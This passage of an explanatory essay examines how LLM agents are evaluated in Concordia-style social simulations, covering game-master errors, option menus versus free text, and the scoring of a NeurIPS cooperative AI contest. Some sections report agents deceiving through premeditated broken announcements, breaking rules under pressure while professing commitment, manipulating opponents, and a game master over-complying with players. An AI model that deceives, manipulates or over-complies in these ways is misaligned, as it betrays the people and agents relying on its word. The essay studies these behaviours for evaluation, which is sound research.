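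Eight people tried the system, with Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B as the model. In one story a girl has to bring her turtle in from a locked garden, and in the other the hero has to get past a wall of fire and solve a riddle to reach a prisoner. All eight finished both stories, and one climbed into the garden through a window instead of dealing with the lock. With so few players and two older models, the study demonstrates the system but doesn't measure its accuracy.

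Checking in code is still useful when a player asserts an outcome. One player tried to use an item that didn't exist in the story, and the code rejected it, as it would reject Mara's purse if no purse were on record. But when two players answered the riddle incorrectly, the model proposed opening the cell anyway, although its prompt contained the right answer. The code could check whether the cell could be opened, but it had no check for whether a player had solved the riddle.

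Jørgensen and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 survey of language models in games, describe a broader tendency towards over-compliance, in which a model game master goes along with whatever the player wants. Neither source gives a rate. Even a low rate would matter in a contest where coins count towards the score, because over-compliance would favour agents that write "I find" over those that write "I look for".

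Checks in code also caused problems. Many players called the turtle by its pet name, Hojita, which appeared in its description. When the model used that name in a proposed change, the code didn't recognise it and rejected the change. The code also always moved items before it moved the player, so the command "go to the kitchen and put the turtle down" failed.

### One model in every role

In many simulations, the same model plays the characters and decides what happens to them. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), for example, simulates laboratory experiments in Concordia and uses Gemma 2 for every model call, including those of the game master.

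This makes some mistakes harder to catch. If Mara's model gives the price of a candle as 3 coins when it is 5, a game master that runs on the same model may accept the wrong price. Using a different model for the game master should help, but EnvSimBench suggests that it won't remove the problem. Three models rejected the same valid latitudes, and four gave a piece of returned equipment the same status, which appeared nowhere in the code. Different models can make the same mistake when an environment's rules differ from how the world usually works.

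When different models compete, the game master may also run on the same model as just one of them. That could give the contestant an advantage, because the game master might interpret its phrasing more accurately or rate its plans as more sensible. OccuBench allows a rough check, and its results show little sign of favouritism. GPT-5.2 came first under all three simulators, and its lead over the average of the other seven agents was 15 points under its own simulator, 13 under Gemini's and 12 under Qwen's. Qwen 3.5 Plus came sixth under its own simulator and fourth under Gemini's. However, each agent worked alone, so OccuBench doesn't test a game master that has to choose between competing agents, which has more opportunity to be partial.

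A tester can reduce the risk by giving the game master a model that no contestant uses and keeping that model the same for every run. The United Nations University's interface for Concordia lets the user choose a separate model for the game master.

### Remedies and their limits

The most basic remedy is to hold the state in code. The components that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe can do this with Mara's coins. This prevents drift in any quantity the builder has chosen to track, but the code still needs a correct report of each event. If a model reads "Mara slips him a few coins and takes the candle" and reports a payment of 3 coins instead of 5, the code will subtract 3.

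Asking the model for structured updates makes such errors easier to find. The model returns "move 5 coins from Mara to Tobias" instead of a new description of the whole market, so a program can check the update and a person can read it later. According to Góngora and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that predicting only the changes sometimes worked better than predicting the whole new state. However, models in EnvSimBench also had to predict only the changes, and they still made many mistakes.

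The next safeguard is to check whether an update is possible. Suppose that Mara has 12 coins and Tobias has 30, and that no money enters or leaves the market. The total must stay at 42. The purse would raise it to 142, and a candle sale in which Tobias receives 5 coins but Mara pays nothing would raise it to 47, so one line of code would catch both. Such checks miss the many errors that produce a possible state, such as a sale at the wrong price, which would leave the total at 42. A rule can also be too strict, as with Hojita, and then it puts the agent with the more unusual vocabulary at a disadvantage.

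Replaying an action shows how much the game master's decision depends on chance. The tester restores the same state, submits the same sentence ten times and compares the results. If Mara's request for credit succeeds six times out of ten, a single run is weak evidence of her skill at asking. A majority vote can reduce random errors. With three independent attempts that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if the game master misreads barter the same way every time, the attempts will all agree on the wrong result. Each repetition also requires another round of model calls.

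Rerunning the whole simulation tests something different. The United Nations University's interface can run the same scenario up to 50 times and calculate how stable the characters' questionnaire answers are. The characters' choices also vary between those runs, so an unstable result doesn't show whether the characters or the game master caused it. The software also has to stay fixed. In *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), the university says it published the exact version of Concordia behind its results, including two small changes to the game master.

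### Reading the numbers from the log

The same interface also lets users get state variables without a ledger. After a simulation ends, a language model reads the log and extracts a history of variables such as morale, budget or health. The user can download the result as a table with one row per variable per step.

Such a table is a model's interpretation of a story, even though it looks just like the output of a ledger in code. Suppose the log records that Mara "pays and leaves with the candle". A ledger would have recorded 7 coins at that moment, or blocked the sale if she couldn't pay. The model has to infer the price from an earlier conversation. If the game master wrongly let her take a 20-coin lantern, the model must choose between a balance of minus 8 and some other explanation. It can't prevent the sale, because the other characters have already reacted to it. Any error in the story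 therefore carries over into the table, and the model can introduce new errors when it reads the log.

Extracting values from logs is still useful for exploratory work. A researcher who later becomes interested in how often characters lent each other tools can get that from old logs, whereas a ledger contains only what its builder thought to record. For a quantity such as morale, which has no exact value, a careful reading of the log may be as good as any other method. For coins that decide which agent wins, the tester should at least compare a sample of the extracted values with a manual count.

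### Testing a particular environment

General benchmarks can't settle whether the game master of one particular market is good enough, because its accuracy depends on the rules, the model and what the agents tend to try. The builder can measure it directly:

1. Collect a few hundred actions from real runs, with the state before each. Add difficult ones on purpose, such as barter, purchases that the agent can't afford, and claims to have found money.
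2. Have two people write down the correct changes independently, without seeing the game master's decision, and set aside the cases where the rules leave room for disagreement.
3. Run the game master several times on each action. Count wrong updates, accepted assertions and refusals of valid actions separately, and note how often the decision changes between attempts.
4. Swap the players' names, the order in which they act and the models behind them, while keeping the state and the attempted actions the same. If the lantern follows the name, the game master is partial.
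5. Recalculate some complete episodes by hand and compare the final balances, to find drift.

Counting each kind of fault separately matters because a single rating can hide the fault a tester most needs to know about. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, human raters scored how well a response fitted the state of the game under one question and penalised invented characters or objects under another.

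The cases set aside in step 2, such as whether Tobias's landlord would wait a week for the rent, have no correct answer. The tester can only check that every agent gets the same ruling on them.

How accurate the game master must be depends on the comparison. Errors that shift the gap between two agents by about 2 coins matter little when one finishes 30 coins ahead, but they make a 3-coin lead unreliable. Showing that the error rate is very low takes many checks. A builder who finds no errors in 150 randomly chosen updates can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, but by equation 13 a rate near 2% would still leave most 50-update episodes with at least one mistake. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 updates without an error. Few builders will check that many by hand, which is a practical reason to let code handle payments and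 use the model only for outcomes that no formula covers.

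## Does offering a list of options change what agents do?

Code can process a payment only if the agent's decision is in a form it can read, and a list of options is the easiest way to ensure that. But an agent may pick an option from a list that it wouldn't have chosen if it had answered in its own words. Suppose Tobias let Mara take the lantern for 12 coins and a promise of 8 more on Friday, and on Friday she has 10 coins. If she is asked an open question about what she does, she might pay, avoid the stall, or hand over 5 coins and ask for another week. If the list contains only "pay Tobias 8 coins" and "keep the coins", an agent that would have asked for more time has to pick one of those instead.

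### What a list removes and suggests

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' descriptions of their own altruism with their choices, and its results depended heavily on which options were offered. In a pilot, each scenario had a selfish, a generous and a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced one every time. The researchers therefore removed it. In the final version, models had to say, for example, whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, and they could answer only A or B. This made the models easier to tell apart, but the resulting altruism score describes choices between two options that no model had chosen in the pilot.

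Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave 307 moral dilemmas to people and to 15 models, first with two options and then with four. One new option was a compromise, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone left out of the original options. Averaged over all the dilemmas, people picked one of the new options about 61% of the time and models about 60%. With only two options, all those choices would have counted as support for one side or the other.

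The wording of the new options seems to have mattered much more to models than to people. Models chose the new options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. Models from other companies showed nearly the same gap as GPT-5, so a preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. But the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the difference. A builder who asks a model to write the menus should still check whether this makes some options more attractive.

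It is less clear whether a list leads agents to do things they would never have thought of. When Hansen and colleagues added sabotage to the list in their energy economy, agents rarely chose it, though they might have chosen it even less often in free text. The effect on good acts is also unclear. Choi and colleagues found that models write good compromises when asked, but Mara's agent would have to think of paying in instalments without being asked.

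The wording of a list can also reveal which answer sounds virtuous. "Honour your debt to Tobias" and "give Tobias 8 coins" describe the same payment, but the first also signals that the scene is about honour. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, suggests that explicit wording lets models recognise what a question is testing and give the socially desirable answer. A default, meaning an option that is already selected unless the agent changes it, is another influence. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) studies defaults and cites an earlier experiment in which people sharing a common resource took more or less of it depending on the default. The effect faded over repeated rounds after the experimenters removed the default.

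The order of the options can also affect what agents do. Suppose a model pays Tobias in 50% of runs and keeps the coins in 20%, whatever the order, but takes the first option on the list in the remaining 30%. It will pay 80% of the time if paying comes first and 50% if it comes second. Shuffling the options gives an average of 65%, which is fairer but still partly reflects their position. A tester should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always labelled its options A and B and showed them in that order, and lists the possible effect of this as an unresolved question.

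### The cost of sorting free text

Free text avoids the menu, but someone has to sort the answers before counting them, and sorting errors can look like an effect of the format. Let *q* be the true share of runs in which Mara pays, *s* the share of real payments that the sorter recognises, and *r* the share of non-payments that it correctly labels as such. The measured share *m* is:

$$m = qs + (1-q)(1-r) \qquad (14)$$

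Suppose Mara pays in 80% of runs under both formats, and the sorter labels 90% of her free-text payments and 5% of her free-text non-payments as payments. Her measured payment rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%, with free text and 80% with the list. The list appears to make Mara 7 points more honest, although she behaves the same under both formats.

Sorting free answers into categories can also favour one agent over another. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used three model judges to mark free answers to news questions. Their disagreements were concentrated in heavily paraphrased answers in Russian and French, and in answers from models that surrounded the main point with explanation. Those questions had known answers, but in a social scene, the decisions of the agent that hedges most politely may be the hardest to classify.

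### Theory of mind from a menu

The broken-window scene from Lombardi and Lenci belongs to a Concordia experiment on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes and intends. Before picking one of the four responses, the listener has to decide whether the speaker's remark is literal or a hint. The experiment consisted of 200 simulations, 40 for each of five versions. The versions differ in who knows about an obstacle, such as a broken window handle, and in whether each character knows what the other knows.

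| Version | Who knows the handle is broken | Knows the other's beliefs | Expected response from the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listener | No | Say that the window won't open |
| 2 | Speaker | No | Try to open it |
| 3 | Both | No | Say that the window won't open |
| 4 | Listener | Yes | Say that the window won't open |
| 5 | Both | Yes | Answer it as a real question about whether the window can still open |

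Lombardi and Lenci ran the test in November 2024 on GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small model at the time. It often failed to pick the expected response in each of the five versions, and telling the characters about each other's beliefs made no clear difference. They conclude that the model doesn't reason about beliefs, and that earlier successes on such tests may have come from familiarity with them.

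They also checked the game master's account of how each response affected the characters. When they asked the same model to rate how well these effects fitted the scene, the highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5. In some cases the event statement left out a belief that the game master needed for the next step.

The low accuracy is hard to interpret. In the window example, a listener can get versions 1 to 4 right without thinking about the speaker's beliefs. It only has to say the handle is broken if it knows that, and try the window otherwise. Failures in those versions could mean that the agent ignored its own memory or had trouble matching a sensible intention to one of the four responses. Those responses came from different versions of the same story, so a wrong answer in one version could be right in another. An agent writing freely might have said, "The handle's broken, but let me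 try", which combines two of them.

The list might also have made the task easier by showing the agent that it could mention the handle. Lombardi and Lenci had no free-text condition, so their experiment can't show whether the list raised or lowered the scores.

### The same question in both formats

Researchers encountered this problem earlier when they gave models questionnaires about political and cultural opinions. A model that has to pick "agree" or "disagree" will state a position that it might not take in conversation. In a spot check that *GYROval* describes, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. The studies it reviews differ on the direction of the effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers looked nearly random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, whereas Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns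 became stronger when models could answer freely.

The effect of answer format is hard to isolate, partly because changing the format often changes other things too. In its multiple-choice version, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to choose one option and not explain their reasoning. Its open-ended version allowed much longer answers and was run both with and without a request for reasoning. Without the run that didn't request reasoning, a difference between the formats might only show that models answer differently when they have room to reason.

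Recent comparisons with matched questions come mostly from medicine and news. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models assessed the same six patients in both free text and multiple choice. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of those passes were in free text and six in multiple choice, so neither format was clearly easier. On one case involving the neck, all seven models passed in free text but only one passed in multiple choice. Some of the 16 differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which a tester could estimate by asking each question twice in the same format.

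*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compared three models on 60 cases. When the cases were written in natural language, answering in free text rather than choosing from a list raised a small Gemma model's accuracy by 16.7 points, but lowered a larger Gemma model's by 10 and a Qwen model's by 6.7. The Qwen difference could easily have been due to chance. The accuracy gap between the two Gemma models was therefore smaller in free text.

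The news study, however, found that models ranked in the same order with or without a list. It asked 850 questions both ways, and models scored lower in free text, by about 15% for several of the stronger ones. A tester who only needs to know which model is better may be able to rely on a list even when the scores are too high.

All three studies use questions with better and worse answers, and none involves keeping a promise or sharing a resource. They give us reason to expect that a list will change some social decisions too, but they don't show which ones. Choi and colleagues' dilemmas are closer to social decisions, but their participants picked from a list in both conditions.

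### When agents say one thing and pick another

Twenty teams from the NeurIPS contest answered a survey about building their agents. Smith and colleagues report that participants frequently saw an agent act differently from what it had said in dialogue. They describe this as a limitation of the language model, but give no rate and did not test the cause. In a mixed scenario, the mismatch could come from the switch from talk to a list, or from the agent breaking its promises.

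Agents break promises even when the format stays the same. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public announcement in six simple games, then asked each model for its actual move. The announcement and the move came from the same set of actions, and the prompt repeated the announcement, so a model couldn't have forgotten it. On average, models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. But they hadn't chosen these promises, and they had instructions to maximise their own payout. They also took 73% of the chances to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, compared with 38% of the chances to gain at the group's expense.

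In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action, and then acted. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the plan already contained a different action from the one announced. In the games where agents broke their word most, over 90% of broken announcements were premeditated. But when GPT-5.2 had to decide whether to volunteer to take a loss that would spare the whole group a larger one, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. As with Kimi's stated reasons in M3-Bench, the private plan may not show what led to the move.

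One of their games shows why counting mismatches isn't enough: two models can have nearly identical rates of "deception" while behaving in opposite ways. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and Llama-4-Maverick 98.4%. GPT-5.2 mostly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, as a selfish liar would. Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole table better off.

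A weak model could plausibly explain the mismatches between what agents said and did in the contest. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and Smith and colleagues read the logs and found agents that lost track of their goals or failed to follow the strategy in their own code. The scaffolds could also have contributed. One team's agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picked the lowest. If that scoring doesn't take the agent's earlier promises into account, the agent can make friendly promises and then choose an action that ignores them. Another team built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning, so some of its mismatches may have been intentional.

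A list of options can also make a promise impossible to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes an agent that could keep its promise but later doesn't from one that never had the means to keep it. The study concerns the abilities of deployed assistants, but the distinction also applies to lists of options. The worker who promised to go slow but could pick only "strike" or "work" had no way to keep the promise, so breaking it wasn't a betrayal.

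More recent models also show gaps between what they say and what they choose. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly gone, let each write an apology of up to 30 words, and then asked them to choose option A (defect) or option B (cooperate). Mistral Large 3 apologised after rounds in which its partner had exploited it, but then defected even when the partner cooperated. In a version where agents could also compensate each other, apologies that came with a payment after a one-sided defection led to mutual cooperation when they were from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral. However, an apology isn't necessarily a promise, and the models were apologising for moves they had never made. The agents also gave their next move only as a letter, so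 the format may have contributed to the gap.

Asking an agent about its intentions doesn't help much either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to following their rules, but broke them under pressure in 3% to 6% of runs. The agents that broke their rules had sounded just as committed as the rest.

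The possible causes should respond to different changes in the experiment:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate promise-breaking | Make breaking the promise unprofitable | Mismatches become rare |
| Forgetting or a gap in the scaffold | Repeat the promise just before the decision | Mismatches become rare |
| A weak model | Use a stronger model with the same scaffold | Mismatches become rare, even where breaking the promise pays |
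| A missing option | Add "something else" to the list | The agent describes the promised act |
| The change of format | Ask for the decision in free text | The agent does what it said |

Several of these can be true at once, and a stronger model may also be better at planned deception. The changes are not difficult to make, and the contest's organisers would learn much more from them than from a count of mismatches.

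### A test of the format

Mara's Friday debt would make a good test of this. The tester saves the simulation just after the week has passed, with her promise in memory, and starts every run from that point. In a third of the runs, the game master asks what she does and accepts any answer. In another third, it offers two options, "give Tobias 8 coins" and "keep the coins". In the rest, it adds a third option, "something else", with room to describe it. All three versions give her the same facts, the same payoffs and the same chance to reason. The tester shuffles the options and their labels, and keeps words such as "honest" and "cheat" out of them.

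The payoff rule has to treat the same act the same way in every version. If Mara hands over 5 coins, the code moves 5 coins whether she wrote this freely or under "something else". To keep sorting errors from looking like a format effect, the tester can rewrite the picks from the lists as ordinary sentences and mix them with the free-text answers, so the sorter doesn't know which format each came from. People should also label a sample to estimate *s* and *r* in equation 14.

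With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Format | Pays 8 coins | Keeps the coins | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Two options | 86% | 14% | not available |
| Two options and "something else" | 61% | 10% | 29% |

Here the two-option list has hidden the compromises but hasn't changed the balance between paying and keeping. In free text, Mara either pays or keeps the coins in 70 of the 100 runs, and she pays in 60 of those 70, which is also 86%. If the third row had looked like the second, with Mara almost never choosing "something else", the list would have narrowed her behaviour even though it allowed any action. If she had kept the coins far more often with either list than in free text, the likely reason would be that she saw keeping them listed as an option.

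A tester needs about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the payment rate from 80% to 70%. The tester also needs to repeat the test in other scenes, such as a strike, where a short list leaves out more of the possible actions.

If free text and the list with "something else" give matching results, a contest could use that list and still record unexpected actions. In the invented example, code could score 71% of the decisions directly, leaving 29% to interpret.

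## Does the money an agent ends with measure cooperation?

The agent that ends with the most money may not be the most cooperative, even when code pays out every coin correctly. Suppose Mara, Tobias and three others work at a mill for 2 coins a day. Workers who strike on the first day earn nothing that day, but if at least three strike, the boss pays all five workers 4 coins a day for the next four days. Mara and two others strike, while Tobias and a friend keep working. Mara ends with 16 coins and Tobias with 18.

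After five days, each striker has 4 × 4 = 16 coins, and Tobias and his friend have 2 + 16 = 18 each. Without a strike, all five would have ended with 10. A tester who scores agents by their final balance will therefore rank the two free riders first. Without Mara, the strike would have failed and Tobias would have ended with 8 fewer coins, but those coins count towards his score and not hers.

Balances of 16 and 18, both well above 10, show that somebody at the mill cooperated, but they don't show who did.

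*Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the NeurIPS contest, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to reach one's own goals while also making the group as a whole better off. It lists promise-keeping and reciprocity among the skills under test, but it ranks entries by their average returns. That ranking makes sense only if more cooperative agents tend to earn higher returns.

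### Choosing the other players

Smith and colleagues try to make the money an agent ends with reflect its cooperation by choosing rules and other players so that the agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. They call such scenarios "cooperation-eliciting". The agent under test is the *focal agent*, and they supply *background players* who follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others do.

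Each focal agent plays in two kinds of group. In *visitor mode* it is in the minority among background players, and has to work out their customs and fit in. In *resident mode* copies of it form the majority, and they have to keep cooperating with each other when an outsider arrives. Both modes come from Melting Pot, an earlier set of two-dimensional game worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains why the partners need to be unfamiliar. Agents can adapt so closely to one another that they appear to improve, but then fail with anyone else.

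In the contest that used those game worlds, the score was the average return of the focal agents, which Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, call the per-capita return:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \qquad (15)$$

Here *m* is the number of focal agents in the group and *Rᵢ* is what focal agent *i* earns. The sum leaves out the background players.

At the mill, the choice of group determines whether this score rewards striking:

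| Group | Average if focal agents strike | Average if focal agents work |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor: two of the other four strike | 16 | 10 |
| Visitor: three of the other four strike | 16 | 18 |
| Visitor: none of the other four strikes | 8 | 10 |
| Resident: four copies, plus one worker who never strikes | 16 | 10 |

When exactly two others strike, the focal agent's decision determines whether the strike succeeds, and the agent earns 6 coins more by striking than by working. The same is true in resident mode, because if one copy refuses to strike, all the copies refuse. When three others strike anyway, the agent earns more by free-riding. When nobody else will strike, a sensible cooperator keeps working, so a low strike rate in that case is not evidence of selfishness.

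A designer who wants money to measure cooperation would use the groups in the first and last rows. But the workers can talk, which can turn one group into another. In the first row, the focal agent earns the most, 18 coins, if it persuades a third colleague to strike and then free-rides by quietly going to work itself. A designer who fixed the background players' choices in advance would not have foreseen this strategy.

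An agent might also work out which mode it is in. If it strikes when grouped with its copies and free-rides when visiting three strikers, it averages 17 coins over those two groups, compared with 16 for an agent that always strikes. At least two contest teams tried something like this. Sherlock looked for other "Sherlock" agents and switched strategy depending on whether it found any, and Secret AIgent tried to detect its clones so that it could cooperate with them. They finished 23rd and 20th of 26 in the main evaluation, so either the detection did not work or it did not help.

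### How the contest ran

The contest took place in autumn 2024. Its 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams eventually submitted an agent for evaluation. The teams wrote only the scaffold. Every agent ran on the same small Gemma 2 model, with a limit on model calls per step, so teams with more money could not win by using a stronger model or more computation.

In the development phase, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then evaluated the final agents on 14 unseen scenarios, which were new variations on the same five substrates with new background players. The teams therefore had to design an agent without knowing who it would be, where it would be or whom it would meet. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a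 society if they didn't know their own place in it.

Some evaluation scenarios did not reward cooperation. The organisers included groups of uncooperative background players, like the mill where nobody else strikes, to check that agents could recognise when cooperation would not work. This is reasonable to test, but agents in those scenarios lose points for always cooperating and gain them for never doing so.

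After the main evaluation, the best entries played together in a final. The tables for the final list the five highest-rated submissions and a ready-made comparison agent called the rational agent, which is presumably why the paper refers to both five and six finalists.

### How well the agents did

The average agent scored 0.426 after equation 9 was used to rescale scores so that 0 is the theoretical minimum for a scenario and 1 is the maximum. Scores varied a great deal between scenarios, with several averaging over 0.5 and one close to 0.9.

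Smith and colleagues may well be right to conclude that there is considerable room for improvement, but a score of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation. The lowest balance at the mill is 8 coins, for someone who strikes with too few others, and the highest is 18. On the rescaled score, Tobias gets 1 for free-riding, Mara gets 0.8 for striking, and a worker in a mill without a strike gets 0.2. Even when the group earns as much as it can, the average is only 0.88, because only workers who leave the striking to others score 1. Without the payoff rules, a reader can't tell how close to 1 a group of ideal cooperators could have come in the contest's own scenarios.

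The published standard error of 0.005 looks very small for 14 scenarios that differed so much. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, choosing a different 14 of the same kind could easily move the mean by 0.05. The published figure probably reflects the number of runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

The comparison with the rational agent is easier to interpret, because that agent faced the same scenarios as the entries. Smith and colleagues estimated each entry's advantage over it with a statistical model that accounts for differences in scenario difficulty. Only five entries were clearly better. Most of the others did about as well as the rational agent or clearly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a March 2025 post announcing the results, reports that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. The two figures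 are compatible, since 15 entries have a higher rating than the rational agent in the main table, but for ten of them the advantage could be due to chance.

### How the rankings moved

The organisers ranked the agents mainly by *Elo*, a rating system from chess. A player gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat, and an unexpected result moves more points than an expected one. The documentation of scorio, a software package for ranking models, gives the usual formula for the expected result:

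$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}} \qquad (16)$$

Here *r* is a rating and *E* is the share of comparisons that agent *i* is expected to win against agent *j*. MegaMind, which led the main evaluation, had a rating of 1588, and the rational agent had 1477. The difference is 111 points, so MegaMind's expected share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)), or about 65%.

The best agent in the contest should thus still lose to the baseline about one time in three. The gaps near the top were smaller. MegaMind was expected to beat the fifth-placed entry only 54% of the time. That entry finished 4 points ahead of the sixth, which missed the final, so each had a nearly even chance of beating the other.

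Smith and colleagues chose Elo because the scenarios had different random settings, which made raw scores hard to compare. Elo uses only which agent did better, so earning one coin more than a rival counts as much as earning ten more. It also assumes that agents can be ranked in a single order of skill. If agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, and the formula will then give each agent a 50% chance of winning contests whose results are certain.

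To see how much the ranking depended on Elo, the organisers recalculated it with methods from voting theory, treating the results as ballots that rank the agents. *Copeland's method* gives an agent a point for each rival it beats more often than it loses to. *Ranked Pairs* starts with the most decisive head-to-head result and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on balance, puts it at the top, and repeats the process with the remaining agents. An experimental variant treats each run as a separate ballot instead of averaging several runs into one.

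The table shows how the six finalists ranked among the 26 agents in the main evaluation, and then in the final. Agents with equal printed scores share the better rank.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Each run a ballot | Final, Elo | Final, voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
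| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind beat all 25 rivals head to head in the main evaluation. In the final, it came last on Elo with 1433 points, behind the baseline it had beaten comfortably in the main evaluation. The final was won by cgcal, which had ranked between 2nd and 13th in the main evaluation, depending on the ranking rule. It would not have reached the final if the organisers had picked five finalists with Ranked Pairs or the run-by-run method.

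MegaMind came last partly because of the rule. The three voting methods that the organisers applied to the final all ranked it fourth, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. Those methods also agree with Elo on the top three, which is good evidence that cgcal was the strongest of the six when they played each other.

Chance could explain some of the movement, since the top ratings were so close. But the agents also faced different players. In the main evaluation they mostly dealt with background players written by the organisers, whereas in the final they faced other teams' best agents. MegaMind chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and the personalities that worked against stubborn or naive background players may have worked less well against the other finalists. The winner tried to infer common ground between the other agents while still pursuing its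 own profit. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them, for instance by running MegaMind with a single fixed personality.

These changes in rank matter because the contest set out to measure an ability that carries over to new partners. An agent that falls from first place to last or fourth when its partners change has shown that it can do well with one set of players. A user who wants an agent that will cooperate with strangers may find the steadier records of fluffyagent and the loss-aversion agent more reassuring.

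### What made scenarios hard

Before the contest began, the designers tagged each substrate with the skills they thought it would require. This was good practice because it stopped them from choosing tags that fitted the results.

Smith and colleagues then estimated how each tag affected scores. The average agent scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. They take this as a sign that the contest tests cooperation, since agents should struggle more when a scenario demands more cooperative skill.

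The inference is weaker than it looks, because there are eight tags and only five substrates:

| Tag | Reality Show | Pub Coordination | Haggling | Labor Collective Action | State Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Calculation | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Negotiation | | | yes | | yes |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | yes | | | yes | |
| Convention following | yes | | | | |
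| Coordination | | yes | | | |
| Hidden information | | yes | | | |
| Social networks | | yes | | | |

Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag. Unless the designers also varied the tags within a substrate, it is hard to tell whether agents did worse because they had to persuade or did better at haggling over fruit for other reasons. For example, two people are easier to keep track of than a village, and the theoretical maximum may be easier to approach. Likewise, convention following appears only in Reality Show, so anything else that made Reality Show difficult would also lower the score for that tag.

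Some of the tags also don't describe cooperation. The designers define negotiation as achieving "the best outcome possible for themselves" through communication with others. By that definition, a merchant who persuades a poorer one to give up her last coin could be an excellent negotiator. None of the eight tags covers promise-keeping, although the announcement listed it first among the skills to be tested.

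### From tags to abilities

Smith and colleagues went on to estimate each agent's separate abilities with a method called Measurement Layouts. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, set out a version of it for the Melting Pot contest:

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1 - \delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_j \lambda_{ij} \qquad (17)$$

Here *δ* is 1 if scenario *i* requires skill *j* and 0 if it doesn't. *θ* is the agent's ability at that skill, and *ρ* is its base chance, or how well it does when the skill isn't required. Multiplying the results for all the skills gives *Λ*, the expected score. Because the results are multiplied, an agent that is very poor at one required skill can't make up for it by being very strong at another.

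Suppose there are only two tags, persuasion and negotiation, and an agent has a base chance of 0.9 and a persuasion ability of 0.6. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in a scenario that requires neither and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in one that requires only persuasion. In practice, the researchers start with the scores and tags and look for the abilities that best explain the scores. If the agent does badly in all the persuasion scenarios, its estimated persuasion ability will be low, whatever the real cause.

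In the Concordia contest, the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. This fits the idea that the contest rewards cooperation, because a group needs someone to stand up to free riders. Persuasion was the main ability that set the top agents apart from the rational agent. This fits the idea less clearly, because persuasion can also help an agent that doesn't cooperate. At the mill, it helps a worker organise a strike, whether they then join it or go to work.

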